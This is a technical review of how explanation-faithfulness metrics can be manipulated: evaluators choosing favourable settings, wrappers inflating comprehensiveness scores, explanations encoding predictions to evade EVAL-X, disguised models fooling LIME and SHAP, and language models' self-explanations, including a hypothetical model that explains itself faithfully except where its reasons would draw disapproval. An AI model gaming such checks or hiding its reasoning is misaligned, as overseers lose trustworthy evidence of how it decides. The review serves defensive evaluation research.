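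The TSEF paper argues that an ordinary attack can be detected because it changes the explanation, and that TSEF removes this warning. Its results support the argument on the LowVar dataset, where explanations were far less well aligned under PGD, an ordinary attack, than under random noise. On the other three datasets, explanations were about as well aligned under PGD as under noise, and the same holds for the other two explainers tested. By this measure, a reviewer would have had no warning of even an ordinary attack on the predictions there. This strengthens the practical conclusion, because an attacker may not need TSEF.

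However, alignment doesn't measure faithfulness. If TSEF alters one heartbeat and the classifier gives the wrong diagnosis because of it, an explanation that highlights that heartbeat correctly shows what the model relied on. The study shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a correct prediction, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on how the researchers decide that an explanation has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues used rank correlation and the overlap between the most important pixels, which both measure how far the new explanation is from the original. Dombrowski and colleagues instead measured how close it is to the target the attack was meant to produce. A close match to the target is less likely to happen by chance, since almost any disturbance changes a heatmap, but few would make it resemble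 a chosen image, such as a picture of a cat.

Pixel-by-pixel measures can also exaggerate how much an explanation has changed. If a thin highlighted outline moves sideways by two pixels, the top pixels before and after may not overlap at all, yet a person would see the same heatmap. The percentage defined in *EXIAA* would show a 100 percent change if every attribution doubled, even though their ranking would stay the same.

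Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, argues that the usual similarity measures make attacks on text explanations look far more successful than they are. These attacks replace words in the text with near-synonyms, and an explanation can list only words that are in the text. In one of Burger's examples, a patient is "worried" about a rash and feels "really sick". The attack changes these words to "alarmed" and "real sickly". The explanations before and after the attack list seven words each and share four of their ten distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 4/10 = 0.40. If any similarity below 0.50 counts as a success, this attack succeeded, even though "alarmed" simply replaced "worried" in third place.

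Burger's remedy gives a replaced word partial credit based on its similarity to the original. In this example, that raises the index to 0.64, so the attack no longer counts as a success. He measured similarity with either GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers, or WordNet, a kind of thesaurus in which two words either are synonyms or aren't. He applied the remedy to attacks that had already counted as successful on two datasets, one of tweets and one of patients' descriptions of symptoms. The table shows the average success rate over four thresholds.

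| Similarity measure | Tweets, unweighted | Tweets, GloVe | Tweets, WordNet | Symptoms, unweighted | Symptoms, GloVe | Symptoms, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 34% | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 0% | 67% | 2% | 1% |
| Rank-biased overlap | 30% | 27% | 29% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| Kendall's distance | 98% | 88% | 93% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Rank-biased overlap changed little in the version shown here, which is the one that weights the top of the list most heavily. Burger's formula defines Kendall's distance as the number of positions at which the two lists have different words. Moving the last word to the top changes the word at every position, which explains why nearly every attack counts as a success by this measure.

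Burger is right that unweighted word counts overstate the damage, but the figures of 1 and 8 percent probably understate it. GloVe gives some credit even to unrelated words, as he acknowledges, and with the thesaurus about a third of the attacks still counted as successful by the Jaccard index. The attacks were also designed to lower the unweighted similarity, because repeating them with the weights would have taken more than a month of computing. An attacker who targeted the weighted measure would look for substitutions that reorder the important words, and might succeed more often than the attacks in the table.

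## How far can an evaluator change the result by choosing the metric's settings?

Burger showed that an attack's success rate can depend on the choice of similarity measure. Similarly, an evaluator can change which explainer ranks first by choosing among settings that other researchers also use, without changing the model or the explanations.

### The choices behind a removal curve

An evaluator using a removal metric must choose how many features to remove at each step. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so removing one at a time takes 784 runs of the model per image, while removing 28 at a time takes 28. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that removing very few pixels can also disturb the network as an adversarial attack does, while large steps give a coarse curve.

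When a metric removes parts of an image, the evaluator has to choose what replaces them. Common choices are black, random noise, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image. Black may work for photographs, but it changes nothing where the background is already black, as in MNIST.

The evaluator may also normalise the attributions, for example by dividing them all by the largest one. This alone can't change a removal curve, because the pixels stay in the same order, but it can when combined with another setting. For example, if three attributions are 4, 3 and 2, subtracting their mean gives 1, 0 and −1. If the software then takes absolute values, the second pixel drops to last place.

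The last decision is how to turn the curve into one number. Some evaluators correlate the model's outputs with the attributions removed, and others take the area under the curve. The area depends on how the horizontal axis is measured. The earlier curve, which fell from 0.90 to 0.40 to 0.20, has an area of 0.475 if the axis is the share of features removed, but 0.95 if each step counts as 1. If the evaluator takes steps half as large and gets 0.90, 0.65, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the area is still 0.475 by share of features, but doubles to 1.90 by steps. Quantus's area function counts each step as 1 by default, whereas *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) divides by the number of features.

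### Searching for a favourable setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of settings as an optimisation problem, in two versions. In the first, the evaluator looks for the setting *a*, within a permitted set *A*, that gives one explainer the best score *F*. In the second, the evaluator also tries to worsen the scores of its rivals:

$$\max_{a\in A}\;F(e_m;a) \qquad\qquad \max_{a\in A}\;\Big(F(e_m;a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'};a)\Big)$$

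Here *e*ₘ is the explanation the evaluator wants to promote, and the other explanations are its rivals. The formulas assume that higher scores are better. The experiments used the area under the removal curve, where lower is better, so the signs reverse in that case.

The permitted set contained three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring) and normalisation on or off. These settings are all common in published work, and their 18 combinations are few enough to try every one. The three explainers were gradient saliency, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples sets of features) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the network, dividing it among the units layer by layer. The images were 1,000 MNIST digits, 1,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 ImageNet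 photographs.

On MNIST, changing the replacement was enough to reverse a result. Saliency beat LRP with uniform noise (20.23 against 25.19, where lower is better), but LRP beat saliency with blurring (19.31 against 22.96).

The table shows results for the second problem. The starting setting was uniform noise without normalisation, with 28 pixels per step for the small images and 224 for ImageNet.

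| Dataset and setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, starting | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 | Saliency |
| MNIST, chosen for LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 | LRP |
| MNIST, chosen for saliency | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 | Saliency |
| MNIST, chosen for KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST, starting | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
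| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet, starting | 129.61 | 124.93 | 128.72 | Saliency |
| ImageNet, chosen for LRP | 128.02 | 123.93 | 131.97 | Saliency |
| ImageNet, chosen for saliency | 167.14 | 147.56 | 167.74 | Saliency |
| ImageNet, chosen for KernelSHAP | 74.93 | 74.21 | 74.66 | Saliency |

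Any of the three explainers can come first on PneumoniaMNIST. Saliency and KernelSHAP were within 0.4 of each other in the settings where they won, a difference that may be due to chance with 500 X-rays. The change for LRP is much clearer, since it went from first place to last by more than 6 points. Saliency stayed first throughout on ImageNet and FashionMNIST. On ImageNet, the search at most shrank saliency's lead over KernelSHAP from 3.0 percent to 0.6 percent.

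These results may understate what a determined evaluator could do. An explainer can do well on the second formula without winning, since worse scores for its rivals count as much as a better score of its own. The setting reported for KernelSHAP on MNIST also isn't the best one by that formula, because the rivals' total exceeds KernelSHAP's score by only 10.26, compared with 21.48 in the starting setting.

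### Fewer steps give lower scores

The scores suggest that Wickstrøm and colleagues counted each step as 1. Removing 28 pixels at a time from a digit gives 28 outputs, with 27 gaps between them. The other two permitted step sizes give 13 gaps and 55 gaps. Dividing three of the MNIST rows by these numbers makes them almost identical:

| MNIST setting | Gaps | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
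| Starting | 27 | 0.933 | 0.749 | 0.887 |
| Chosen for KernelSHAP | 13 (inferred) | 0.928 | 0.748 | 0.887 |
| Chosen for saliency | 55 (inferred) | 0.935 | 0.756 | 0.895 |

In both chosen settings, the search seems to have kept uniform noise and changed only the step size. This changed the unit of the scores but hardly changed the curves.

The unit matters most for the first problem, where the evaluator improves one explainer's score without regard to the others. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, an improvement of 69 percent. The lower score probably comes from the largest steps, since fewer steps automatically reduce it. If so, the average height of the curve fell only from 0.93 to 0.60, or by 35 percent. The largest improvement was for saliency on PneumoniaMNIST, at 82 percent, which becomes 62 percent on the same assumption. (The paper's text mentions an improvement of 130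 percent, but a positive score can't fall by more than 100.)

The reversals don't depend on the unit, because all three explainers in a row have the same number of steps.

An evaluator can largely avoid the choice of step size by measuring the model's output at random points on the curve and averaging. Møller and colleagues show that this average has no bias and bound its error. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound implies that with 200 random points, the estimate for one image falls within 0.1 of the full area at least 96 percent of the time.

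### Why the replacement can decide the winner

For the earlier credit score of 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, the gradient ranks *a* first and gradient × input ranks *b* first.

| Change to each feature | Score when *a* goes first | Score when *b* goes first | Better explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0 | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | Gradient × input |
| Subtract 0.5 | 8, 6.5, 6 | 8, 7.5, 6 | Gradient |

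In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for linear models. When zero is the replacement, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two explainers that cover parts of the image get the best possible score. When the evaluator adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that saliency and SmoothGrad are best, but their proof of this has a sign error. The noise raises the features on average, so altering those with the largest weights first pushes the score up fastest and gives the worst area. The conclusion does hold if the noise lowers the features, or if the metric counts only the size of the change. In every case, the best order under added noise depends only on the weights, while under zero replacement it also depends on the applicant's values.

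The same effect may explain the MNIST reversal. LRP, like gradient × input, tends to give black pixels little attribution. The gradient can be large at a black pixel next to a stroke, where a bright dot could make one digit look like another. Uniform noise puts bright dots there, but blurring leaves most of the background black.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 explainers on an ImageNet classifier, using 11 ways of replacing removed pixels. The deletion metric removes the most important pixels first. Its ranking of the explainers changed greatly with the replacement, both on this classifier and on a vision transformer. The result independently supports Wickstrøm and colleagues and extends Tomsett and colleagues' comparison of two replacement colours.

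Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and adds the most important pixels back, ranked the explainers much more consistently on the first network. However, about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from real data, so the consistency may reflect how the network handles such images more than it reflects the explanations.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking. Picard and colleagues tried ten replacements on twelve explainers and found that this difference still depended on which replacement they used. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) similarly proposes scoring an explanation relative to its inverse. This can cancel effects common to both, such as a model's loss of confidence on any altered image, but not the advantage that zero replacement gives to gradient × input in the credit example.

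None of the existing replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. A generated background looks realistic but can restore the removed evidence. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, replacing the removed snow with generated snow leaves the prediction intact. Picard and colleagues optimise an image until the network's last layer receives only zeros, and use that image as the replacement. This replacement gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying realistic than the others, but that doesn't show that the resulting ranking is correct. Each model needs its own image, so an evaluator who follows this method has to change the metric's settings whenever the model changes.

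### Averaging ranks over all the settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every permitted setting and averaging the ranks, so that no single setting decides the result. They call the average the Mean Resilience Rank:

$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

*M* is the number of explainers, and *R*ₘ(*a*) is 0 for the explainer with the lowest score under setting *a* and *M* − 1 for the one with the highest. Applied to the four PneumoniaMNIST settings above, the method gives:

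| Setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen for LRP | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen for saliency | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chosen for KernelSHAP | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average rank | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Average divided by 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP wins, although it comes second under most of the settings. If whoever draws up the permitted set leaves out the last setting, the average ranks become 0.67, 1.33 and 1.00, and LRP wins. The result also depends on which explainers are compared. With all three, LRP ranks ahead of saliency, but without KernelSHAP the two tie, because each beats the other under two settings. Ranks also ignore margins, so a lead of 0.4 counts as much as a lead of 6.

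Averaging over all the settings takes much more computing. Scoring one ImageNet photograph takes 448, 224 or 112 runs of the model, depending on the step size. Combining all three step sizes with three replacements and two normalisation options takes 4,704 runs for each explainer, 21 times as many as the starting setting alone. Half of these runs are redundant if normalising leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

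Wickstrøm and colleagues report averages across the four datasets of 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for saliency. These figures need checking. LRP's average on FashionMNIST is 0.33 with no variation, which would mean it came second under every setting, yet it came last under the starting one. Saliency has the worst average on ImageNet, even though it came first under all four settings reported there. If it had done badly under the other 14, the searches for settings that suit its rivals would probably have found one of them. Perhaps the code ranked the scores in the wrong direction.

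*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) chooses an explainer's configuration partly by its average rank over several pixel-flipping metrics. Comparing that explainer with others on the same metrics is fair only if the others were tuned the same way.

### Fixing the settings in advance, or publishing every result

An evaluator can fix one setting before seeing any scores. This needs no extra computing, and it prevents the evaluator from trying many settings and reporting only the most favorable result. Suppose an evaluator tries nine settings on three equally good explainers, and the winner under each setting is independently random. Any given explainer then comes first at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)⁹, or about 97 percent. In practice, results from different settings are correlated, so the probability would be lower.

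A setting fixed in advance can still be biased. For example, someone who has read the MNIST results and wants to promote LRP could commit to blurring before starting. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues that some metrics based on altered inputs may simply encode a preference for particular explainers. For such a metric, one can define an explainer that matches it exactly by minimising the metric's error on every input.

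Publishing the results for every permitted setting would expose a choice like this. Readers who saw both MNIST results would know that the order of saliency and LRP depends on the replacement. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* shows how to measure this dependence for faithfulness correlation by varying the replacement, the patch size and the number of runs. *VARSHAP* (2025) falls short of full reporting, but it lists each metric's settings and uses both black and uniform replacements for faithfulness correlation. However, a range of results may not identify a single best explainer, and a developer who needs one still has to decide which settings matter.

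The two approaches work better together. Before the comparison, the evaluator can write down one main setting, the permitted alternatives, the explainers and how much tuning each explainer will get, then publish the main result alongside all the others afterwards. The main setting should fit the explanation's purpose. For example, a lender who tells applicants why their scores differ from the average should replace features with average values, while a lender who tells them what a small change would achieve should change the features slightly.

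Quantus also recommends including a random explanation as a control. If it scores as well as the real ones under some setting, the evaluator has a reason to drop that setting, provided they adopted this rule before the comparison began. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest collecting standardised results in an open database. Database maintainers with no stake in any explainer would also be better placed than an explainer's inventors to choose the permitted settings.

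## Can an explanation score high without being faithful?

An evaluator can influence a comparison through the metric's settings. Entrants can influence it too, because they know the formula in advance and can build a model or an explanation to suit it. This is called score gaming when it raises the score without making the explanation more faithful.

### A wrapper that pushes scores to their limits

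Comprehensiveness can't exceed *c*, the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full text, and sufficiency can't exceed 1 − *c*. In their sum *c* cancels, so the total can't exceed 1:

$$\big(c-m(x\setminus e)\big)+\big(m(e)-c\big)=m(e)-m(x\setminus e)\le 1$$

Hsia and colleagues illustrate this with a short film review that a model classifies as positive with 0.7 confidence. Without the highlighted words, the confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the model instead returned 0 for the shortened review, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the maximum. If it returned 1 for the highlighted words alone, sufficiency would be 0.3, also the maximum. In both cases, the highlights and the 0.7 confidence on the full review stay the same.

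Their film-review wrapper does this automatically with a second network, the case detector, which sorts every text into one of five cases: a full review, the highlighted words from a review the model called positive or from one it called negative, and the remaining words from each of these two kinds of review. They trained the detector on each review in the training data in full, with only its highlighted words, and with only its remaining words. The wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in the matching label for highlighted words and 0 for remaining words.

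The table shows results for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The highlights were the top 10 percent of words. "Total" is comprehensiveness plus sufficiency.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, films, original | Comprehensiveness, films, wrapped | Total, films, wrapped | Detector accuracy, films | Total, BoolQ, wrapped | Detector accuracy, BoolQ |
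|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 91.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 91.2% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 93.7% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 85.0% | 0.77 | 92.2% |

Random highlighting, which does not depend on the model, scores higher with the wrapper than any real explainer does without it. On BoolQ, the wrapped totals follow the detector's accuracy exactly, from attention weights at the bottom to LIME at the theoretical maximum, so the scores there mostly measure how well the detector works.

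The figures for random highlighting on film reviews are identical to those for BoolQ and seem to have been copied from there. Their sufficiency of 0.12 looks too high, because the wrapped score of 0.89 for attention weights implies that the average confidence on film reviews was about 0.89 or more. That leaves at most about 0.11 for sufficiency, even with a perfect detector. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, random highlighting rose from 0.04 to 0.91.

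The wrapper lowered the classifier's F1 score by at most 1.5 points on any dataset, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a full text as a shortened one. When the detector correctly classifies a full text, explanations based on attention weights stay the same because they come from one run of the original model on that text. LIME and Integrated Gradients also run the model on altered inputs, so their explanations are guaranteed to stay the same only if both methods query the original model inside the wrapper.

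Deleting the highlighted words destroys the wrapped model's confidence even when those words are random. The metric therefore can't be defended just by saying that the wrapped model is a different model and that the deletions do affect its confidence. The score measures how the model responds to shortened texts, which nobody will ask it to classify in practice.

The trick also requires control of the model. Entrants can't add a wrapper if the evaluator supplies one fixed model and they submit only explainers, but they can if the benchmark lets them submit their own models.

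### Explanations that encode the prediction

Some text classifiers work in two stages. The first stage selects a few words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words may not be a faithful explanation of the decision, even though the second stage receives no other input. If developers train the two stages together, the first can decide the label itself and signal it through the words it selects. For example, it might select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The second stage would then predict every label correctly, but the punctuation wouldn't show why the first stage classified a review as positive or negative.

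Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X in 2021 to catch this. It trains a separate network on randomly masked texts with their true labels, then tests how accurately that network predicts the label from the explanation's words. The network never learned the code, so it can infer very little from a comma. Hsia and colleagues count an encoding as detected if the network's accuracy is more than 10 points below the classifier's.

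Two encodings can avoid detection. The first uses word counts. For a review that the classifier calls positive, the program selects the words with the highest ratio of frequency in positive reviews to frequency in negative ones. If "superb" appears in 6 percent of positive reviews and 1 percent of negative ones, its ratio is 6, so the program prefers it to "plot", which is equally common in both. The program uses the predicted label but no other information about the classifier, which was 92.5 percent accurate on film reviews.

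| Words in the explanation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

EVAL-X detects this encoding at one or five words, but not at ten or more.

The second encoding queries the evaluator's network and selects a word that the network assigns to the desired label. With a copy of the network, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy. To test the encoding without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the network on the same data and took a majority vote. With 100 words, EVAL-X's accuracy was 91.0 percent, against 92.5 for the classifier. They say that this version avoids detection from 50 words upwards, but by their figures a single word also avoids it, with 84.0 percent against 89.0.

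Whether this is a fault in EVAL-X depends on what the score is meant to measure. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words support the label, which is different from whether the classifier used them. For example, the earlier classifier calls a review positive whenever it sees a certain studio's name, so a faithful explanation would name the studio. The word-count program selects "superb" instead, and EVAL-X still gives it a good score because "superb" is real evidence that a review is positive.

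### AXE, a metric that uses only real data

Slack and colleagues' attack is a harder test for a metric. It uses a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses this attack to compare two perturbation metrics with its own metric, AXE.

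The first perturbation metric, PGI, makes random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and averages the change in the model's output, so higher is better. The second, PGU, does the same for the features ranked lowest, so lower is better. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, which introduced AXE, shows why a model built to fool an explainer may also fool such metrics. If a metric measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output at noisy copies of the input, using squared error and Gaussian noise, LIME's explanation gets the best possible score. As the noise shrinks, the best explanation becomes the gradient, and with a different choice of altered inputs it becomes SHAP's.

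AXE avoids artificial inputs. For every input in the dataset, it does the following:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those features, find the *k* most similar inputs in the dataset.
3. Predict the majority class among the model's predictions for those *k* inputs.
4. Check whether this matches the model's actual prediction for the input.

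The score is the share of inputs for which it matches:

$$\text{AXE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i=f(x_i)\big]$$

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction from the neighbours and *N* is the number of inputs.

The lender's disguised model shows the difference. It scores real applicants by postcode, but uses income for any row whose third column isn't the sum of the other two. In the table, the perturbation test sets one feature of the applicant (1, 1, 2) to zero. The AXE scores are for *n* = 1 and cover all four kinds of real applicant, assuming they are equally common and ties are broken at random.

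| Feature named by the explanation | Fall in the applicant's score | AXE |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.50 |
| Postcode (correct) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Third column | 0 | 0.75 |

The perturbation test scores income higher because setting income to zero creates a row that matches no real applicant, while AXE scores postcode higher because real applicants with the same postcode always get the same score. The third column determines the score when it is 0 or 2, but when it is 1, half the applicants score 1 and half score 0.

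### Ten disguised models

Rawal and colleagues built ten disguised models from three datasets. The German Credit models secretly favoured men, and the models for COMPAS (data on reoffending) and Communities and Crime favoured white people. Each model was designed so that either LIME or SHAP would wrongly name a harmless decoy feature. German Credit had two models, one for each method, both with a single decoy. The other two datasets had four models each, because each method had a version with one decoy and a version with two.

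Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand rather than generating them with LIME or SHAP. Each explanation gives all the importance to a single feature. A metric passes if explanations based on the protected feature, sex or race, score better on average than those based on a decoy.

| Metric | Models passed | Models passed if unrelated features count too |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
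| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The perturbation metrics failed 10 of their 20 tests under the study's rule. Two of PGU's seven failures were partial, because PGU ranked the protected feature above one decoy but not the other.

The last column applies a stricter rule to the published averages: the protected feature must also score higher than unrelated features. On one COMPAS model, for example, PGI passed the original test with 0.006 for race and 0 for the decoy, but unrelated features averaged 0.067. An auditor relying on PGI would have avoided the decoy but still missed the discrimination. Under the stricter rule, AXE's lead is larger than in the study's own count.

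However, the test suits AXE particularly well because, on real inputs, one feature determines each prediction and each explanation names one feature. The study doesn't show how AXE would rank actual LIME or SHAP explanations, which spread importance over many features, when the model also uses many features.

AXE's scores also need a baseline. Explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1.000, but those that named unrelated features scored between 0.53 and 0.79. Suppose a model approves 76 percent of applicants. Neighbours chosen by an irrelevant feature are mostly approved, so if *k* is large they nearly always predict approval, and AXE is about 0.76. A score of 0.79 for this model could therefore be weaker evidence of faithfulness than 0.65 for a model that approves half its applicants. An evaluator should report the score of a randomly chosen feature alongside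 the explanation's.

Scores for a single explanation are even coarser. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* scores four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using five neighbours. The gradient gets 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. These scores seem to be the shares of neighbours with the right prediction, so one different neighbour could have given two of the explainers the same score.

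### When an unused feature scores as well

AXE gives high scores to explanations that name features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. In the earlier example, income and income tax had a correlation of 0.99, and one model used only income, approving everyone whose income was above average. An explanation that names income scores about 1.00 on AXE. One that names tax, which the model ignores, scores about 0.955 if *k* is large, because income and tax are on the same side of their averages for 95.5 percent of applicants. That is within the range of scores that the correct explanations got in the ten tests. If income and tax were perfectly correlated, the two explanations would get the same score.

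An explanation can even score higher by naming a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a model adds an applicant's salary and bonus, which are independent and vary by the same amount, and approves everyone whose sum is above average. The dataset also has a column for total income, which the model ignores. With *n* = 1, an explanation that names total income scores about 1.00, while one that names salary scores about 0.75. With *n* = 2, an explanation that names salary and bonus also scores about 1.00. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* suggests computing AXE for every *n* and taking the area under the resulting curve, but an explanation that ranks total income first would still score higher.

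This weakness arises because AXE uses only the dataset, the explanations and the model's predictions. Two models that make the same predictions on the dataset therefore get the same scores for the same explanations. Rawal and colleagues want a metric to favour different explanations for models that reach similar predictions in different ways, but AXE can do this only where the predictions differ. AXE ignores how a model behaves on artificial inputs, which defeats the disguise but also means that AXE can't measure what happens when someone changes tax and leaves income alone.

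Explanations could also encode the prediction, much as they do with EVAL-X. A program could try each feature in turn and name the first whose nearest neighbours have the right prediction. If half the applicants are approved, an irrelevant feature succeeds about half the time, so with ten independent irrelevant features, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The explanations would score almost 1 without naming anything the model uses.

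An auditor could notice that the named feature changes from one applicant to the next for no apparent reason. AXE alone wouldn't reveal this, because by design it allows a different explanation for each applicant.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model can explain its answer in words, and researchers have tried to score these explanations too. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed the Counterfactual Test, in which the evaluator inserts a word into the input. If the model's answer changes, the word was influential, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. The score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention.

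*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The language model Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building, and had to say whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. It gave 99.8 percent probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the matter. After the evaluator changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8 percent to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish", so it failed the test.

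A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the repetition contains every influential word. Siegel and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical model that answers at random and then repeats the input. It scores 1, although the words it mentions have no connection to the words that influence it.

Their remedy is to use the correlation between influence and mention. An explanation then gains by mentioning influential words and loses by mentioning others. An earlier version, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures influence by how much the model's probabilities change. Siegel and colleagues propose a simpler one, which records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. It explains 92 percent of the variance in the earlier version's scores and doesn't need the probabilities, which some companies don't release.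 If *t* is the share of influential words mentioned, *u* the share of other words mentioned and *r* the number of influential words divided by the number of others, the correlation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}\,(t-u)}{\sqrt{(rt+u)\,\big(r(1-t)+1-u\big)}}$$

If mentions have no connection with influence, *t* and *u* tend to be equal and the expected score is 0. When the explanation repeats the whole input, *t* and *u* are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. The published proof that the score tends to 0 does not cover this case, so a programmer has to decide what to return, and 0 is the sensible choice.

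The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the inserted words are influential. On ComVE, a common-sense dataset, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the Qwen model's answer. The table gives the correlation for two constructed sets of explanations, one short and one detailed, first when 14 of 1,000 insertions are influential and then when 500 are. The shares mentioned are the same in both cases.

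| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | Correlation, 14 influential | Correlation, 500 influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 of 14 (43%) | 20 of 986 (2%) | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Detailed | 12 of 14 (86%) | 200 of 986 (20%) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Whole input | 14 of 14 | 986 of 986 | 1.00 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

Short explanations score higher in the first case and detailed ones in the second, although the explanations are the same in both. Siegel and colleagues found the same preference for short explanations when they asked the Qwen model for explanations of different lengths.

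They therefore propose another score, F-AUROC. The evaluator asks for explanations of several lengths, plots *t* against *u* for each length, and measures the area under the outline of the points. Both explanations in the table score 0.86, because the area doesn't depend on how many words are influential. Repeating the input scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. A model whose mentions are random would tend to score slightly above 0.5 in practice, because the outline includes points that land above the diagonal by luck but not those that land below it.

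Across 75 language models released by early 2025, larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones of the same family. But the tasks were ordinary, such as spotting which sentence violates common sense, and Siegel and colleagues point out that on such tasks a plausible explanation is also likely to be faithful. A capable model could score well by giving the reason a person would expect. The result is weak evidence that explanations are faithful when a model has a reason to hide how it reached its answer.

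Models could still game the test in other ways. The test only checks whether the word appears, so an explanation that calls "greyish" irrelevant counts as mentioning it. The evaluator inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model that learned which ones tend to be influential could list those and explain nothing else. Siegel and colleagues' most worrying example is a model that learns to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its reasons. If such cases were rare in the test data, its average score would hardly fall.

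### Possible defences

Hase and colleagues proposed adding randomly masked copies of each text to the model's training data, so that shortened texts become familiar to the model. If developers do this before release, the evaluator scores the model that people will use, which isn't true of retraining methods such as ROAR. This training should reduce errors caused by the model's erratic confidence on fragments. It won't stop the wrapper, because the wrapper's detector only has to tell fragments from full texts, which is just as easy when the model has seen fragments before. Hsia and colleagues also object that making the inputs familiar doesn't by itself show that the scores measure faithfulness.

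An evaluator can instead score explanations with something the entrant doesn't control, such as the separate network in EVAL-X or the nearest neighbours in AXE. The film-review wrapper doesn't change either score as long as its predictions for ordinary inputs stay the same. However, both metrics measure what the explanation reveals about the label or the prediction, which may differ from what the model used. Keeping the evaluator's network secret offers limited protection, because anyone with similar training data can build imitations of it, as Hsia and colleagues did.

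Combining metrics helps if they have different weaknesses. Random highlights on a wrapped model get high comprehensiveness, but a test of how well the highlights predict the model's output on real reviews should expose them. Similarly, AXE may give a high score to an explanation that names tax instead of income, but changing tax alone would show that a model that hasn't been manipulated doesn't use it. A dishonest lender could still defeat both kinds of test. Suppose its model uses postcode, and another column, such as distance to the nearest branch, tracks postcode closely. An explanation that names distance scores well on AXE. Changing distance alone creates an unrealistic row, and the lender can build its model so that its output changes sharply on such rows, so the explanation scores well on a perturbation metric too.

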